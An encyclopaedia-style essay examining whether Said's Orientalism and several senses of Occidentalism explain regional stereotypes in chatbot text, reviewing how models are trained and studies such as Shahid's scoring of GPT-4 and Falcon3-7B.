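# Orientalism and Occidentalism as explanations of regional stereotypes in language model text

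## What Orientalism, Occidentalism and the stages of model training are

Orientalism is a Western way of writing about the East that fixes it as the West's opposite and supports Western power over it. The word had older, more neutral uses, but Edward Said, a Palestinian-American professor of literature, gave it this meaning in *Orientalism* (1978), drawing on British, French and American writing about the Arab world and Islam. Occidentalism has several meanings but usually refers to fixed images of the West. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have used both terms to try to explain why these models describe some regions in stock phrases and treat others as the norm.

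For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot why Lebanon fell into civil war in 1975, and it answers with ancient sectarian loyalties, clan honour and a political culture in which compromise is seen as weakness. The user then asks why Northern Ireland had thirty years of violence from the late 1960s, and the chatbot answers with rigged electoral boundaries, unfair allocation of public housing, a police force with few Catholic members and misjudged security operations.

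Each reply might pass a fact-check. But Lebanon also had institutions to blame, including a parliament with six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones, a ratio based on the 1932 census. Northern Ireland also had what a writer might call culture, including marches, murals and inherited grievances. Swapping the two styles of explanation could produce replies that are about as defensible. It is odd that the replies explain one region by its culture and the other by its institutions, but a reader who saw only one reply would probably not notice.

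### Said's argument

Said also began with the Lebanese war. A French journalist who visited Beirut in 1975–1976 wrote with regret that the ruined city centre had once seemed to belong to "the Orient of Chateaubriand and Nerval", two French writers who had travelled there in the nineteenth century. To the journalist, the important loss was a European picture of the place, and the people who lived and were suffering there seemed almost irrelevant.

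Said used the word Orientalism in three senses, which he considered interdependent. The first is an academic field, in which an Orientalist is anyone who teaches, writes about or researches the Orient, whether as a philologist, a historian or an anthropologist. By convention the field began in 1312, when a Church council decided to set up chairs in Arabic and other languages at five universities. The second sense, a style of thought, is much wider. It covers any writing that builds theories, novels or political accounts on a basic division between East and West, including work by Aeschylus, Dante, Victor Hugo and Karl Marx. The third sense, an institution for ruling the Orient, is narrower and more recent. In Said's account, from roughly the late eighteenth century Britain and France dealt with the Orient through a connected apparatus of scholars, officials, soldiers and writers, who described,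 taught, settled and governed it. The United States took over the role after the Second World War.

Of Said's senses of Orientalism, the style of thought applies most easily to a language model, which is neither a university department nor a colonial government. Said would not have been content with that sense alone, because he thought it disingenuous to believe that Europeans had invented their Orient out of a need of the imagination, regardless of who held power over whom. It is harder to tell whether anything in the making and selling of chatbots corresponds to the institution for ruling than whether their prose resembles Orientalist writing.

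Said tied the three senses together with the idea of a discourse, which he borrowed from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. For Foucault, a discourse is a body of statements, backed by institutions, that settles in advance much of what a person can sensibly say about a subject. Said argued that Orientalism had become so authoritative that nobody could write about, think about or act on the Orient without taking account of the limits it set, although he added that it did not by itself determine what people said.

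Said disagreed with Foucault on one point, the importance of the individual author. Foucault thought the individual author matters very little, but Said believed that particular writers had left a lasting mark, at least in this field, and he spent much of *Orientalism* on close readings of them. Foucault's view may fit language models better, because a model's text comes from a mass of mostly anonymous writing and has no single author whose career and travels a critic could study.

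#### Latent and manifest Orientalism

Said divided Orientalism into two layers. Manifest Orientalism consists of the views people state about Oriental society, languages, literature and history. Latent Orientalism is an almost unconscious certainty, underlying those views, that the Orient is separate, eccentric, backward, sensual and passive. Said claimed that knowledge of the Orient changes almost entirely in the manifest layer, while the latent layer stays more or less constant. Popular summaries sometimes define the layers differently. An explainer in The Conversation, for instance, equates the manifest layer with explicit policies and ideologies that institutions act on, whereas Said's definition covers stated views of any kind.

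Said's best case for the distinction comes from Jacques Waardenburg's study of five eminent scholars of Islam who worked between the 1880s and the years after the First World War. The scholars disagreed with one another. Ignaz Goldziher admired Islam's tolerance of other religions, and Louis Massignon all but identified with Muslim mystics. Yet Said reads all five as taking the inferiority of Islam for granted, and he thinks this agreement mattered more than their differences of method. One of them, Christiaan Snouck Hurgronje, went straight from his studies to advising the Dutch government on how to handle its Muslim subjects in Indonesia.

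Applied to chatbots, the distinction between manifest and latent Orientalism suggests that a company could teach a model to be courteous about every country and change only the manifest layer. This hypothesis is interesting but hard to disprove, because a theorist can always find something latent beneath polite prose. Critics have long accused Said of taking inconsistent positions on similar questions.

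#### How texts draw authority from earlier texts

The part of the book most relevant to language models is its account of how writing about the Orient sustained itself. Said observed that every writer on the subject assumes some precedent and relies on earlier knowledge, and he called Orientalism "a system for citing works and authors". For example, to describe village scenes in Syria, the French poet Gérard de Nerval copied passages word for word from Edward William Lane's *Manners and Customs of the Modern Egyptians*, a standard work of the 1830s. Lane was describing Egypt, but his name carried authority for the Orient as a whole.

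A more recent chain includes an article that Harold Glidden, a retired member of the US State Department's intelligence bureau, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 1972. In four pages, Glidden drew a psychological portrait of more than 100 million Arabs over 1,300 years, for which Said counted four sources. Glidden claimed that Arabs live in a culture of shame, can function only in situations of conflict and do not value objectivity, and that this explained why they would not take the rational course and make peace. These claims clearly resemble the invented answer on Lebanon. Two years later, the political scientist Gil Carl Alroy asked in the magazine *Commentary* whether the Arabs wanted peace, and quoted Glidden as his main evidence.

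Said explained the mechanism with a fable about lions. Someone reads that lions are fierce, then meets a fierce lion and comes to trust the author. If the book also gave advice on handling lions, and the advice worked, the reader trusts the author even more and the author writes again. Other books follow on the fierceness of lions and its origins, until the subject has narrowed from lions to their fierceness. By then the recommended way of handling lions may well make them fiercer. Said wrote that such texts can create "the very reality they appear to describe". He called the habit of trusting them over direct experience a textual attitude, and thought it most likely when people meet something unfamiliar and threatening, or when a book appears to have worked. A model that has learned about Lebanon only from text has no direct experience to check the text against.

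#### Why a list of stereotypes is a thin version of the theory

A list that describes the East as exotic, despotic, sensual and backward leaves out most of what Said claimed about Orientalism. Such a list is still convenient, because a program can count the words on it.

Said argued that Europe grew stronger and surer of what it was by contrasting itself with the East, so a description of one side always helps define the other. A researcher who collects only what a model writes about Egypt or Iran leaves out the West and has half of the evidence. The two invented replies above are informative only when compared with each other.

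A list of adjectives also misses the rules of method. Said summed up the principal dogmas of Orientalism as four:

- An absolute and systematic difference separates a rational, developed, humane West from an aberrant and undeveloped Orient.
- Abstractions about the Orient, especially those that rest on its classical texts, are preferable to direct evidence from modern life.
- The Orient is eternal, uniform and unable to define itself, so a general vocabulary from outside is necessary and even objective.
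- The Orient is at bottom something to fear or to control.

A writer can follow the two rules about evidence and vocabulary without a single insulting word. Much guidebook prose does so, with affection.

Reviewing the *Cambridge History of Islam* of 1970, Said also asked whether we learn more about two people in politics by knowing that they are Muslims or Jews, or by knowing that they are disadvantaged in certain concrete ways. He accepted that both descriptions have their uses, but complained that Orientalists routinely put the Islamic category on top. This is probably the most useful passage in *Orientalism* for testing a chatbot, because it narrows a large thesis to something a person can check, the order and weight of causes in an explanation.

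Said told his readers to look at style, figures of speech, setting and narrative devices, and not at "the correctness of the representation". He denied that he was defending a real Orient against a false one, and he warned against treating Orientalism as a set of lies that would disappear once somebody told the truth. If he was right, a benchmark that scores a model's statements about the Middle East as true or false will largely miss Orientalism as he described it.

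Said's thesis was also partly about quantity. He cited an estimate that Western authors wrote around 60,000 books on the Near East between 1800 and 1950, and said there was no remotely comparable figure for Near Eastern books about the West. This imbalance exists regardless of how the books describe their subjects.

Later users of the book tend to forget how narrow its evidence is. To keep the material manageable, Said confined himself to the British, French and American experience of the Arabs and Islam. He left out India, Japan and China almost entirely. He also left out most German scholarship, and reproached himself for it. Anyone who finds Orientalism in a chatbot's answers about Vietnam or Nigeria is extending the theory to places for which Said did not make the case, which may be sound but requires separate evidence.

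### Four senses of Occidentalism

Said remarked that nobody was likely to imagine a scholarly field called Occidentalism that was symmetrical to Orientalism. Nobody studies half the globe as "the West" from a fixed position. On the last page of his text, he added that "the answer to Orientalism is not Occidentalism". Other writers have nevertheless used the word for at least four different things.

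The most familiar use of "Occidentalism" comes from the writer Ian Buruma and the philosopher Avishai Margalit. A review in Times Higher Education, *Chain of hostility ties those who hate the West* (2005), gives their definition as "the dehumanising picture of the West painted by its enemies". In *Occidentalism*, a talk on their book of that title, Buruma (2004) presented the idea as the other side of Said's insight and denied that it was an attack on Said. He said that he and Margalit were interested in a view of the West so dehumanising that those who hold it are prepared to commit mass murder, not in ordinary criticism of American foreign policy or dislike of Hollywood films.

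The caricature depicts the West as successful and efficient but without a soul or roots, a view Buruma recalled hearing often in India, Japan and China. Margalit knew nearly the same contrast from Eastern European Jews, who used to describe German Jews as ruthlessly efficient, materialistic operators. At a conference in Kyoto in 1942, Japanese intellectuals discussed how to "overcome the modern", by which they meant the West, but could not agree on what the West was. Some blamed Europe, while others wanted to join forces with Europe, as a fellow ancient culture, against "Americanism", which they considered shallow.

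That last word came from Europe, where the German philosopher Martin Heidegger had used it. Buruma and Margalit argue that a good deal of anti-Western prejudice has Western roots. German writers of the First World War had already contrasted their own heroism with the comfort-loving bourgeois of Britain and France. Buruma and Margalit acknowledge in *Ideology, Power and the War Against the West* that Islamists added the idea of Western civilisation as literal idolatry. Because of these mixed origins, a model could pick up the idea of a soulless West from English and German books as readily as from Arabic or Chinese ones, so the idea's presence in a model's text is by itself weak evidence of where the model learned it.

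The Egyptian philosopher Hassan Hanafi used "Occidentalism" to name a field of study he wished to found. In his Arabic *Introduction to the Science of Occidentalism* (1991), he proposed that scholars in the Arab and Muslim world study the West, as Western scholars had long studied the East. Europe would lose its standing as the source of universal knowledge and become one culture among others, with a history and limits that outsiders could describe. Hanafi hoped this would cure his own side's sense of inferiority. His plan keeps the division between an Eastern self and a Western other, which Said wanted to loosen. It is a programme for scholars and contains no prediction about which stereotypes a language model will produce, though it does raise the question of who examines whom.

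**A counter-discourse in domestic politics.** Xiaomei Chen, a scholar of Chinese literature, showed in *Occidentalism* (1995) that images of the West in China after Mao were often about China itself. She distinguished an official Occidentalism, in which the government portrayed the West as a threat to support nationalism and discipline at home, from an anti-official one, in which intellectuals praised an idealised West to criticise their own rulers. Her main example is *River Elegy*, a 1988 Chinese television series that contrasted an inward-looking civilisation of the yellow earth with an open, ocean-going civilisation of the blue sea. The contrast was crude history, but it was an effective way to say on state television that the country needed reform. Chen's work implies that a flattering picture of the West in Chinese text is not simple evidence of Western cultural dominance, because the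 author may have had a domestic opponent in mind.

In the collection *Occidentalism: Images of the West* (1995), the anthropologist James Carrier examined what Westerners assume about their own societies when they describe other people's. Anthropologists often contrasted Melanesian societies, supposedly based on gifts, with a West based on commodities. The contrast holds only if one ignores the presents, favours and family obligations that are common in Western life. Carrier's general point is that essentialism, the explanation of what people do by an unchanging nature in their culture, requires an essence for both societies being compared, so simplifying Melanesians implicitly simplifies Europeans too.

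Fernando Coronil, a Venezuelan anthropologist, took this idea further in his essay *Beyond Occidentalism* (1996). He argued that Occidentalism is the condition that makes Orientalism possible, not its mirror image. He used the term for ways of describing the world that divide it into bounded units, separate the histories those units share, turn difference into rank, make the result look natural, and so help keep unequal power in place. The invented answer on Lebanon fits this description well, because it places the causes of the war inside Lebanese culture and leaves out France, which ruled the country at the time of the 1932 census.

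These uses differ so much that a finding of "Occidentalism" in a model could mean almost opposite things. A model that calls Western life cold and greedy could fit Buruma and Margalit's use of the term, while one that never characterises Western life and explains Western events by laws, budgets and elections could fit Carrier and Coronil's. The Western self-image that Carrier and Coronil describe is the natural counterpart to Said's theory. It is also the hardest of the four to detect, because much of it lies in what a text leaves out.

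### How a language model is trained

Whether Orientalism or Occidentalism explains what chatbots write depends partly on how developers train them. Training has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training.

In pretraining, developers run a neural network, which is a very large adjustable mathematical function, over a corpus of web pages, books, articles and computer code. The corpus for a current model contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it) over the corpus. If authors who mention Beirut often go on to write about its contrasts, the network learns to give words about contrasts a higher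 probability after a mention of Beirut, without anyone having to intend this or write a rule about it.

The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled voice. If given the first lines of a Victorian travelogue or a Cairo newspaper editorial, it will continue in the same style. If given only a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

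Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or increasingly other models, write example requests with good answers, and the network trains much as before, learning to predict the words of each answer. In preference training, judges choose the best of two or more answers to the same request. In the classic version, developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer *A* a score *r(A)* such that the probability of a judge preferring *A* to *B* equals 1 / (1 + e^−(*r(A)* − *r(B)*)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Newer methods skip the separate reward model, or use a model as the judge, working from written guidelines.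 All these methods train the model towards somebody's idea of a good answer, including an idea of what a balanced account of a civil war looks like.

The second stage of training uses far less text than the first and involves far more deliberate choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early case. The base model, GPT-3, had trained on about 300 billion tokens. For post-training, the team hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and used about 13,000 requests for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. Companies have since changed nearly every part of this method, but both differences between the stages remain.

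This makes the phrase "training data" ambiguous. A claim that a chatbot's stereotypes come from its training data may refer to the pretraining corpus or to the post-training examples, and the two readings support different theories. If the source is the corpus, the analogy with Said is close, because the model is reproducing a huge inherited archive, including its travel books and chains of citation. The base model should then already show the pattern. If the source is the post-training examples, the more likely causes are a company's guidelines and the habits of the people or models that wrote and judged the answers. The pattern should then be weak or absent in the base model and appear in the assistant, and a modest set of new examples might remove it.

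Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is the obvious way to tell whether a stereotype comes from the pretraining corpus or from post-training, but the answer may not be clear-cut. Post-training may add nothing new about Lebanon and only select one of the many voices the base model can imitate, say that of an American reference article, to answer every question. The content would then come from the corpus, and the post-training examples would have determined the voice. The stages also affect each other over time, because developers now use older models to write many of the examples for newer ones, and the web pages that go into the next corpus already contain a good deal of chatbot prose.

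## The view that language models inherit Orientalism

The simplest explanation for why a chatbot writes about the Middle East in the way Said described is that it learned from the texts he studied. For two centuries European and American authors have written travel books, histories, news reports and policy papers about the region. Pretraining corpora contain some of these texts and many later ones that draw on them. A network that learns to predict the next word in such material also learns which causes writers usually give for civil war in Lebanon, whom they tend to make the subject of a sentence about reform, and which political ideas they choose to define.

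Özer (2025) argued in *Artificial intelligence reinvents Orientalism for the digital age*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, that new AI-generated text about the East repeats old ideas because the data generative AI learns from includes nearly two centuries of Orientalist literature. Özer's evidence was a study of image generators in South Asia, which at most makes the claim about text plausible.

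*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) developed the view further and tried to measure it. Shahid, an independent researcher, argues that colonial-era hierarchies reach generated text through corpora that absorbed them long before language models existed. On this account, post-training targets the wrong problem, because rewarding disclaimers and penalising slurs makes the model better at disclaimers without changing how it explains the region.

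### How old books could reach a new model

Taken literally, the claim about two centuries of books is doubtful, because those books would make up very little of a model's training data. Said put the number of Western books on the Near East written between 1800 and 1950 at around 60,000. If every one of them were online and averaged 100,000 words, they would come to about 8 billion tokens. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi pretrained Falcon3-7B, a small model, on 14 trillion tokens, according to the model's published description, *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* (2024). The books would make up less than a tenth of one per cent of such a corpus. Their share of the text about the Near East would be larger, but probably still small compared with that of thirty years of online news, encyclopaedia entries and forum posts.

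Some of the vocabulary of empire has also changed its associations. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compared a language model of Victorian text with a modern BERT model by plotting fifty nineteenth-century terms about civilisation and empire on a map that places related words close together. "Progress" was near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary" in the Victorian model, but near "improvement", "invention" and "machine" in the modern one. A two-dimensional map of fifty hand-picked words is weak evidence, and a follower of Said could reply that only the manifest layer of Orientalism has changed. Still, the result counts against the idea that Victorian associations carry over unchanged into a model of modern text.

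The view therefore depends on writers repeating earlier writers, as when Alroy quoted Glidden and Nerval copied Lane. Modern reporters and textbook authors would have to pass on the old structure of explanation, mostly without having read the old books. This is more believable than direct inheritance but harder to test, because a poor explanation in a 2015 news report could descend from Lane or result entirely from the reporter's deadline.

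Software can also classify people in an Orientalist way without having inherited Orientalism. *Data orientalism* (Kotliar, 2020) is about the distance between the people who develop algorithms in one part of the world and the users those algorithms affect in another. Shahid summarises the charge as collapsing non-Western diversity into manageable categories. Developers who know little about the people they are sorting could arrive at crude categories without any colonial texts in their data. The term "data orientalism" therefore describes a parallel in how systems classify people, and explains little about where a chatbot's prose comes from.

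### Five predictions

If models inherit Orientalism, five predictions about their text follow from Said's account, and a reader can check each one. Each concerns a difference between how a model writes about the region and how it writes about the West.

One sign that a model has inherited Orientalism would be that it treats the region as a single whole. Said found that Orientalist writing presumed "the whole Orient hung together in some profoundly organic way". A chatbot would do the same if it made claims about "the Arab world" or "Middle Eastern culture" that hold only for some countries, classes or generations. People generalise about Europe too, so this would be evidence of Orientalism only if the model generalised more about the Middle East than about Europe.

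If this view is right, the model should also deny people in the region agency, the capacity to act on their own purposes. Shahid, drawing on the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, looks for this in grammar (passive verbs for local actors), in narrative (change as something that happens to the region) and in analysis (outside forces as the cause of events that local people organised). The last of these is in some tension with Said's politics. A critic of empire would want the invented answer on Lebanon to include France, which it left out, but an answer that dwelt on foreign interference could score worse on agency.

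Placing the region in an earlier time follows from the dogma that the Orient is eternal. The anthropologist Johannes Fabian called this the "denial of coevalness", the failure to treat the people one describes as one's contemporaries. A model might write that a society is "not yet ready for" elections, or list stages of development with Western countries at the end.

Exotic description is closest to the popular idea of Orientalism, and it can be flattering. A sentiment analysis program would rate descriptions of fragrant souks and ancient mysteries as highly positive. Shahid scores romantic and disparaging descriptions together because both portray the region as outside ordinary reason. Shahid calls the romantic ones latent Orientalism and the disparaging ones manifest Orientalism, but Said used these terms differently.

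The remaining prediction, which matters most for Shahid's results, is that the model treats Western categories as neutral. It might analyse Egypt in terms of secularism and civil society without mentioning that these ideas have a European history, but present Ibn Khaldun's fourteenth-century theory of group solidarity as Arab or Islamic. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty called Europe the "silent referent" in writing about the history of other places. A model that labelled only the non-Western ideas by origin would support the prediction, but its use of Western terms alone would not, because Egyptian political scientists use them too.

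### Why a toxicity score is the wrong test

Most automatic measures of bias are not designed to detect any of this. To apply Said's theory to ChatGPT, researchers asked it to write in the voice of people from different cultures. They then scored the 2,460 resulting texts for toxicity with a program that estimates how hostile or rude a passage is. Texts with Arab personas scored higher than texts with Western ones.

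This result is relevant to prejudice, but it is hard to interpret. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that giving ChatGPT the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled its toxicity compared with the default settings. A gap between Arab and Western personas may therefore depend on which personas the researchers picked. More importantly, a toxicity scorer would not flag an affectionate guidebook or Snouck Hurgronje's memoranda to the Dutch government, so scores could be equal for every culture even if all five predictions were true.

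### Seven scores for GPT-4 and Falcon

Shahid designed the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score to measure the structure of an answer instead. It covers the five predictions and adds two dimensions. The first, intelligibility asymmetry, means explaining Middle Eastern events by culture or religion and comparable Western events by institutions, as in the invented replies on Lebanon and Northern Ireland. The second, legitimacy and authority, concerns the use of labels such as "regime" and "strongman" when the writer does not explain why people in the country accept that authority.

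Shahid put 140 opening questions to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct, the assistant version of the Abu Dhabi model. Some questions called for a description, some called for a comparison between Middle Eastern and Western cases, some dealt with gender, class or diaspora, and some challenged the model to examine its own assumptions. Shahid followed each with three more questions, about institutions, who has the authority to interpret them, and the values assumed in the answers. This produced 280 conversations of four turns each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then used a codebook to score every conversation on each dimension from 0 (the pattern is absent) to 3 (the pattern organises the whole response).

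The overall score is the average of the seven dimension scores. One conversation opened with a question about what people simplify when they generalise about a region, whose experience disappears, and whether this happens equally to "Middle Eastern and Western societies". Falcon scored 3 on five dimensions and 2 on the other two, for an average of 2.71. GPT-4 scored 0 on every dimension. It had named Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers among the people such generalisations leave out, and had acknowledged that the simplification is often unequal.

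These are the averages over all 140 conversations with each model:

| Dimension | GPT-4 | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Region as one whole | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Denial of agency | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Western categories as neutral | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Culture for them, institutions for us | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| Earlier time | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exotic or deficient | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | 1.77 | 1.64 |
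| Overall | 1.73 | 2.18 |

Falcon scored higher in 104 of the 140 pairs of conversations and GPT-4 in 21. In the other 15, their scores were within a tenth of a point of each other. The gap was largest on agency, where Falcon received the maximum score in 78 conversations and GPT-4 in three. Exotic description, which most people would think to look for, had the lowest score for both models. Shahid also found that Falcon did worst relative to GPT-4 on questions that called for causes, such as those about power (1.83 against 1.09).

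Falcon did much better than GPT-4, scoring 0.43 against 2.57, in one conversation about how citizens' contributions to political debate are framed in the Middle East and in the West. GPT-4 described Middle Eastern participation as "restricted", "state-controlled" and "closely monitored", with Western democracy as the unspoken norm. Falcon described citizens who resisted what they saw as outside threats and drew on religious and national ideas, which it presented as legitimate. A fair objection is that many governments in the region do restrict and monitor political debate. None of the seven dimensions depends on accuracy. Said would have approved of that, but it means a model can score badly for a true statement.

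Shahid coined the term "Said-washing" for a disclaimer about diversity followed by the generalisation it warns against. A typical answer first grants that the Middle East has many countries, cultures and histories, then analyses "Middle Eastern societies" as one thing. Claude found Said-washing in 123 of GPT-4's 140 conversations (87.9 per cent) and 88 of Falcon's (62.9 per cent). Shahid's test is whether the answer uses the diversity in its explanation. An answer passes if, for example, it distinguishes Lebanon's power-sharing from Egypt's military rule and gives each a different cause.

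Direct challenges to a model's framing seldom changed it. By Claude's count, 125 of the GPT-4 conversations contained a real challenge, and GPT-4 revised its framing in 24 of them. It usually added caveats instead. Only 16 Falcon conversations contained a real challenge, too few for a comparison.

Said-washing is a useful name for a recognisable habit. But the rates at which models do it are less informative than they look, because any careful writer generalising about twenty countries will probably begin with a qualification. Shahid attributes Falcon's lower rate to its greater Orientalism, arguing that a model with less awareness has less need to display it, but a higher rate would have fitted the theory just as well.

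### Whether the scores describe the models

Shahid acknowledges most of the study's weaknesses. All the conversations were in English. The answers date from October 2024 to January 2025, and neither model is close to the most capable current models. A single model did all the scoring, and Shahid did not calculate inter-rater reliability, which measures how much scorers working separately agree. In a pilot, Shahid and the scoring model both scored 20 conversations, and Shahid revised the rubric until they roughly agreed. This aligned the scoring model with one person's judgement, which may be good but which nobody else has checked.

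Shahid also considers whether Claude, the scorer, might favour GPT-4 as a Western model itself, and dismisses the worry because GPT-4 came out better than Falcon. Favouritism would produce the same result, so GPT-4's better result is not evidence against bias, though it does not show that Claude was biased.

The comparison between the models cannot show whether a model's origin matters, because Falcon3-7B is far smaller than GPT-4. It has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Small models tend to write flatter, less qualified prose, which the rubric penalises. Shahid proposes testing a Western model of similar size, such as Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, as a control. A score near Falcon's would make size the likely explanation, while a score near GPT-4's would make origin a serious candidate.

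A more basic problem is that Falcon3-7B was the wrong model for the question. Shahid says it learned from substantial Arabic content, and concludes that building a model in the region with Arabic data did not make it less Orientalist. But its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, lists only English, French, Spanish and Portuguese as its languages. The Brazilian-Portuguese modelling paper *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) gives the same four for the Falcon 3 family. When the institute later built an Arabic version, its engineers reported in *Introducing Falcon-Arabic* (2025) that Falcon 3-7B "originally lacked Arabic support" in its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They had to add 32,000 Arabic tokens and continue pretraining on Arabic text.

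So the study compared two models trained mainly on European languages, one of which, Falcon, came from Abu Dhabi. This may suit the inheritance view, since similar corpora should produce similar structures. But the comparison doesn't test the effect of Arabic data or Shahid's proposed remedy of adding much more scholarship in Arabic, Persian, Turkish and Urdu. It also leaves no basis for suggesting that Arabic training explains why Falcon did slightly better on legitimacy.

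#### The shared high score

Shahid trusts the scores for treating Western categories as neutral the most. GPT-4 averaged 2.49 and Falcon 2.58, and more than half the conversations with each model received the maximum score. Because the averages are so close, the difference in the models' size cannot explain the habit, and Shahid infers that both models learned it from the Western material they share.

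The reasoning about size is sound, but the models shared more than their training material. They answered the same opening questions in the same language, and the same scorer graded their answers with the same rubric. Any of these could raise both scores.

The wording of the questions is a plausible cause, since many asked for a comparison between the Middle East and the West, which already divides the world in the way the rubric penalizes. In the conversation where Falcon averaged 2.71, one complaint was that it treated "Middle Eastern societies" and "Western societies" as single units, but the question had used both terms. A better model might have challenged the wording, as GPT-4 partly did, but repeating the user's terms is weak evidence that a model has inherited an Orientalist view.

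The rubric may be responsible too. It penalizes answers that use Western frameworks without acknowledging that they are Western. People writing ordinary English about politics rarely mention that "the state" or "civil society" is a concept with a European past, even when they are writing about a European country such as Belgium. If Claude gave the same high scores to an Egyptian political scientist's article in English, or to an answer about Belgian coalition talks, the score would mostly reflect a convention of academic English. Shahid reports no such comparison, although it would take little work.

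Shahid also observes that, for GPT-4, this score correlates with the other six (0.44 to 0.79), and takes this as a sign that it anchors them. But a single scorer who gives seven marks to one conversation will often let a general impression influence all of them, as teachers do when they mark essays on several criteria.

The high score is partly real, though, because the rubric does not fail every text. GPT-4 scored zero when it discussed how regions get simplified. Most likely, both models write in the idiom of Western social science, and the scores exaggerate how much this has to do with the Middle East in particular. Human readers of other chatbots have found something similar.

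### What later studies add

The closest thing to a repeat on newer chatbots is a South African study, *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026). The researchers collected 112 outputs from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, and read them themselves. Sixteen were answers to questions about development, such as what developing countries need. The other 96 were stories about characters whose names suggested different South African communities.

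When asked about the difference between the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds, all four chatbots began with a caveat about the terms and then used them as a plain description. ChatGPT called "underdeveloped" problematic but kept to the developed/underdeveloped framing throughout. Copilot produced a table that contrasted strong, diversified economies with weak, agricultural ones. This pattern is Said-washing, although the researchers did not use that term, and they found it without Shahid's rubric or an automatic scorer.

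The chatbots' omissions bear more directly on Western categories. None mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, or cited African theorists such as Samir Amin and Achille Mbembe on this question. On aid, they all recommended local ownership and capacity building. Only one of sixteen answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's well-known attack on the aid system, and only as an example of the debate. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that the answers briefly mentioned colonialism, but argue that African thinkers hardly appear as people who explain Africa. This is close to Said's complaint that the Orient could not define itself.

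In the stories, characters with Black African names tended to start from hardship, while those with Afrikaner names had plans. ChatGPT gave Mthokozisi Sithole a notebook of half-written poems and goals that felt impossibly big. It gave Schalk a timetable that ran from a family celebration to joining the engineering society at university. Both are young men, so gender does not explain the contrast. Mthokozisi is ambitious, so the story does not simply deny him agency, but he has to overcome his circumstances, while Schalk only has to follow his schedule.

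McKenna and Tshuma call their study small and exploratory, and it shares some of Shahid's problems. They knew what they were looking for, and their question about the "underdeveloped world" introduced the category they then criticised. A short encyclopaedia article might also omit Rodney. The study is also about Africa, which Said's argument did not cover. It adds evidence that chatbots disclaim and then generalise, since four chatbots from four companies did so a year after GPT-4 and Falcon gave their answers.

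King, Abbas and Jegić (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, compared what ChatGPT wrote in English and Arabic and found anti-Palestinian bias in both, including the omission of historical and legal context and of the refugees' right of return. They interpreted the outputs as reproducing Orientalist discourse. Omissions on one bitterly disputed subject could also come from a company's caution, in which case post-training would explain them better than ideas inherited from the nineteenth century.

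*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tests the prediction about time more systematically, though it was not designed to test Said's theory. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as religion, obedience and tolerance and has been repeated over more than two decades. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' estimates most resembled survey results from before the latest round, by between 4.5 years for Gemini and 7 years for Claude.

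The models also understated change. In ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the typical estimate captured from 45 per cent (Claude) to 68 per cent (Qwen) of the real movement. Daryani and colleagues call this temporal flattening and connect it with essentialism, since a model that gives much the same values for 1999 and 2023 makes the values of one moment look like national character.

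The ten countries include Germany, Canada and the Netherlands as well as Turkey and Thailand, so the pattern only partly resembles Said's eternal Orient. The models placed Iran most accurately, and four of the five worst errors concerned Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Three of the four models also placed countries further towards tolerance and self-expression than the surveys did, which is the opposite of what someone expecting a backward East would predict. Fiction written by models may be similarly static across nationalities. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, most of them for named nationalities, and found that the stories were homogeneous and contained little change.

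The prediction is that models depict the East as stuck in the past more than the West, so a model that depicts every country this way does not confirm it. The lags that Daryani and colleagues report are averages over 36 countries, so they cannot show whether the lag is larger for Egypt than for Germany. Splitting them by region would fairly test the prediction for estimates of public opinion, but not for prose, because a model can estimate Iranian survey answers correctly and still describe Iran as a country that is still becoming modern.

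## The view that the centre is now the rich English-speaking world

Some researchers accept that models favour certain countries over others but deny that the division is between East and West. If models had simply inherited the division Said described, they should treat Japan much like Egypt and Portugal much like the United States. These researchers think models favour rich countries or English-speaking ones, so Seoul might well do better than Naples. The two explanations predict different favoured countries, and the evidence for wealth comes mostly from text, while the evidence for English comes mostly from pictures.

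### Twenty million forced choices

The largest study is *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026). Between March and May 2025, these researchers at Oxford and the University of Kentucky put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each question asked which of two places had more of some quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A standing instruction required the model to answer with only one name, and ended with "You have to pick one."

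The researchers compared places on 311 qualities, including political stability, better pizza and smellier people. The places were 197 countries and territories, the states of the US and Brazil, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

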